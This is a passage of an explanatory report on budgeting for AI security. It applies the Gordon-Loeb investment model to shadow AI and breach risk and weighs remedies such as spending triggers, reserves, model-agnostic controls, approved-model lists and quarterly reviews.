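The $700,000 does not show what a company would save by getting rid of shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the 602 organisations are not a statistical sample, that IBM studies different organisations each year, and that Ponemon estimated the costs instead of taking them from accounts. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger or less careful in other ways. The rise from 20% to 43% probably reflects wider use of AI and may partly reflect better detection.

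The difference is still useful as a high guess. If a company has a 10% chance of a breach in a year and shadow AI adds $700,000 to the cost of a breach, the extra expected loss is $70,000 a year. That would pay for regular searches of network logs and expense claims, but not for a new department.

### Why security schedules slip

The evidence behind a security budget is old by the time teams spend the money. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), security teams use IBM's report each summer to justify the next year's budget. The 2026 edition covers breaches from March 2025 to February 2026. On 1 January 2027, those breaches will be 10 to 22 months old, and all of them happened before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

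Companies are also slow to discover what has gone wrong. The organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. At that speed, a breach that began on 1 May would last until the following 3 January, when a new budget would be in force.

Poor visibility into AI tools makes it hard to put projects in order. A team can't estimate how long it will take to secure tools it hasn't found yet, so it has to find them first, and the rest of the schedule is a guess until then.

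Insurers can also change the order of a security team's work. In Pentera's survey, 48% of companies had installed at least one security product because their insurer required it, and 44% had an insurer that wanted proof of penetration testing on their AI systems. A team that planned to spend the spring on monitoring its own model might have to do the insurer's test instead, because the company needs the insurance.

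New AI models create unscheduled repair work. According to CDW, the number of publicly catalogued software flaws rose from about 30,000 in 2023 to about 50,000 in 2025. Most of them don't affect any given company, but each company has to work out which ones do.

Managers may respond by buying tools. Pentera's respondents ran an average of 47 security products, and 68% had more than they did a year earlier. In December 2025 only 11% had a tool made specifically for AI security, but 64% were evaluating such tools. BCG describes new vendors appearing to address AI risks while established ones charge more for AI features. A company that signs a three-year contract now could end up with a product designed for a model it no longer uses. A one-year contract may cost more per year but is probably the better choice until the market settles.

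The people who adopt AI are usually in more of a hurry than the people who secure it. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told IT Brew that competition for AI tools had people "moving too fast" to inspect the models and surrounding software they bring into their companies. If the security team inspects an AI system after staff depend on it, the team has to fix problems without switching the system off, which takes longer.

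### Working out how much to spend

CDW cites a survey by the security company Expel in which 40% of 164 finance leaders said that quantified risk reduction would make it easier to justify more security spending. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the best-known method for producing such a figure.

They start with a company that has some security already and is deciding how much more to buy. Let v be the probability of a breach if it spends nothing extra, and L the loss from a breach, so that the expected loss is v × L. Spending z more dollars lowers the probability to S. In the simplest version of their formula,

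S = v / (1 + αz)

The number α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, and it takes $300,000 to cut it to a quarter. Each extra dollar therefore does less than the one before. The company's net benefit is the fall in its expected loss minus what it spent:

Net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

It should keep spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the two are equal. Calculus gives the reduction from one more dollar as αvL / (1 + αz)². Setting this equal to 1 gives (1 + αz)² = αvL, so the best amount to spend is

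z* = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

If αvL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing extra. The table below assumes a loss of $10 million and an α of 0.00001. Gordon and Loeb's L is the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the table also assumes that an attack is certain.

| Breach probability with no extra spending | Expected loss | Best extra spending | Breach probability after spending |
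|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $216,000 | 3.2% |
| 20% | $2 million | $347,000 | 4.5% |
| 40% | $4 million | $532,000 | 6.3% |

When the probability quadruples, the best spending rises only about two and a half times. It also stays well below the expected loss, falling from 22% of it in the first row to 13% in the last. Gordon and Loeb prove that the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss for this version of the formula. For the two broad families of formulas they study, the limit is about 37%.

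In the same example, suppose a company budgets for a 10% probability and better attack tools raise it to 40% early in the year. It spends $216,000 and is left with a 12.6% chance of a breach. Its spending and remaining expected loss total about $316,000 more than they would with the right budget. If the company instead budgets for 40% and the probability is 10%, the excess is about $158,000. Budgeting for 20% keeps the excess below $77,000 whether the probability turns out to be 10% or 40%.

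In this example, a company that can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 40% should lean towards spending more than a 10% probability justifies. Many companies face roughly this uncertainty, because an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

### The limits of the Gordon-Loeb model

The result depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured for AI security. Gordon and Loeb use 0.00001, but only in an example to illustrate the formula, with a loss of $400,000. If a dollar bought half as much protection as in the table, the best spending at a 20% probability would be $432,000 instead of $347,000. If it bought a tenth as much, the best extra spending at a 10% probability would be zero.

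The best amount to spend also depends on the shape of the formula. In Gordon and Loeb's second family, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the best spending rises with the breach probability and then falls. With an α of 0.00001 and a loss of $400,000, the best spending is zero when the probability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Text that staff can paste into any chatbot on their own phones might be an example of such exposed information. A company might do better to limit who can see that text than to monitor every phone.

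The 37% limit doesn't always hold either. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that mathematicians have extended it to many other formulas, but that two other papers found cases where it fails. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, reports that tests in several settings had at least partly confirmed the Gordon-Loeb model, but those tests came long before companies were hosting language models.

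Several of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions fit AI badly. They assume a company makes the whole decision at one moment, but a new open-weight model can change the risk afterward. Krutilla et al. (2021) have since extended Gordon and Loeb's model to account for changes over time. The original model also considers only one threat to one set of information, so it doesn't cover a flaw in a base model used by several of a company's tools. And it excludes catastrophic losses, because a company that a breach could bankrupt would want to spend more than the formula suggests.

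They also assume that a company can buy security in any amount. Under the table's assumptions, a small company with $1 million at stake and a 20% breach probability should spend about $41,000, which is less than a specialist's salary. It would have to pay for part of a specialist's time, for example through a managed service.

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they haven't modelled conflicts of interest between senior managers and the CISO. The cost shift from self-hosting creates a similar conflict between engineering and security. The original model also counts only the company's own losses, but Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe a later version that adds losses to others, which matters for suppliers. If a breach has a 20% probability and would cost a supplier $10 million and its customers another $5 million, counting the customers' losses raises the best spending from $347,000 to $448,000.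 A supplier has no reason to spend the difference unless contracts, regulators or lost sales make it pay for its customers' losses.

Gordon and Loeb point out no simple way exists to find the probabilities either. A company can still use the model to compare budgets under several guesses, but a finance director should distrust anyone who uses it to defend a single figure.

### Triggers and reserves

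One remedy is to approve some spending in advance and release it if a specified event happens. Companies already react to events, though mostly without a plan. IBM (2026) reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest AI models could do in cyberattacks, while 64% planned to after a breach of their own.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. According to ComplexDiscovery, the 64% refers to all 602 organisations, but the 85% refers only to about 356 that answered a second survey in May 2026 and had heard of the new models. Both figures describe intentions, and IBM sells security products. It is fair to conclude that news about AI models affects budgets, but not that it affects them more than a breach does.

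News is also a poor trigger, because companies first hear about a new model from the developer that wants to sell it. A better trigger would be an event that also prompts a review of the threat model, such as a report from AISI or CAISI that an open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra.

A usable trigger needs a sum of money, a list of what the money will buy, and a named person who can release it. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a board could approve $216,000 for the year and agree to release another $316,000 if such a report appeared. The report wouldn't prove that the company's own breach probability had risen to 40%, so the named person would still have to judge whether the full sum made sense. They might have only days to decide, because Z.ai gave two weeks' notice that it would release GLM-5.3's weights.

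CDW argues that companies lose speed, coverage and credibility when they find money only after an incident or a failed audit. That is plausible, but CDW does not compare companies that have planned triggers with those that don't.

A reserve is the money that a trigger releases. *Security Planning 2026*, from the market research firm Forrester, advises security leaders to plan their budgets for volatility, but gives no evidence that those who do so have fewer breaches. BCG's figures give a rough idea of how large a reserve might need to be. Spending that grows by 12% instead of a planned 7% ends the year about 5% over plan, so a 5% reserve would have covered the average overrun in 2025, though individual companies' overruns probably varied a great deal.

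If the finance department takes back unspent reserves in December, the security team has an incentive to spend them in November on something it doesn't need. The two departments could agree beforehand to keep unused money in the reserve for the next year. Even with a reserve, finding outside specialists takes time. A company that signs a contract with them in advance, and pays them a small fee to be available, can use the money much faster than one that starts looking in the week of the trigger.

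### Controls that serve any model

Another remedy is to spend first on controls that will still work after a change of model. A gateway that records every request, whichever model answers it, would have kept working through Revolut's changes of model. Permissions, isolated environments for agents and patched servers also remain useful when the model changes. A team can schedule work on these controls at fixed times and keep model-specific work, such as testing a compressed copy for refusals, in short blocks that it can move.

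IBM's breach study somewhat supports this order. Among organisations that suffered a breach of an AI model or application, the two most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. These weaknesses don't depend on which model a company uses.

There is only weak evidence that access controls prevent AI breaches. IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach had lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across all the breached organisations in the study, 60% reported no access controls on AI models and data. The difference could mean that the controls help, but people who have just had an AI breach are also more likely to judge their old controls improper.

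In IBM figures reported by ComplexDiscovery, breaches cost about $226,000 less than average at organisations that managed identities and access well, and about $208,000 more at those with complex security systems. Ponemon measured each factor separately and did not establish that any of them caused the difference. BCG found that leaders whose companies had more AI-specific controls were much less likely to report serious harm from AI flaws, leaks to AI tools or shadow AI. Well-run companies tend to adopt more controls and to have fewer incidents anyway, so neither result shows how much a company would gain by adding a control.

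Shared controls don't cover every AI risk. The most expensive AI incidents in IBM's study were attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data, at $6.07 million on average, and prompt injections, at $5.89 million. Cloud misconfigurations that affected AI cost $5.25 million. Good permissions limit the damage from prompt injections, but a company still has to test how each model responds to these attacks.

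### Approved-model lists and shorter reviews

A list of approved models keeps testing costs predictable. If testing a model costs $10,000 and a company repeats the test every quarter, three approved models cost $120,000 a year and ten cost $400,000. Staff can also use the list to see which models they can use without asking. For an open-weight model, the list should include the name of the exact file, as the threat model does.

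In IBM's study, approval processes became less common while shadow AI became more common. ComplexDiscovery reports that 38% of the organisations had a strict approval process for AI in 2026, down from 45%, and that 29% regularly checked for unapproved AI, down from 34%. IBM studied different organisations in the two years, so these figures don't show that weaker approval caused the rise in shadow AI. Strict approval may also push staff towards unapproved tools. If approval takes six weeks and a better open-weight model appears every month, some engineers won't wait. An approval list probably works best with a quick provisional answer, such as permission to try a model on public data while the security team tests it.

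A company can find out whether staff keep to the list only by searching its logs and expense claims. If it has little money for AI security, it could start with this search, which also shows how much AI it has to protect.

Shorter review cycles are the cheapest of these remedies. CDW recommends that CISOs move money between risks throughout the year instead of repeating last year's allocation. The only figures on frequency come from Pentera, which found that 80% of respondents whose companies ran quarterly penetration tests felt at least somewhat confident about their AI security, compared with 71% of those whose companies tested annually. Pentera sells such tests, and the figures measure confidence, which a company could gain without becoming safer.

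In a quarterly review, the security team and the finance department could leave the total budget unchanged and check which models and suppliers have changed, whether any trigger has been met, and which projects protect something the company no longer uses. Money from cancelled projects could then go into the reserve.
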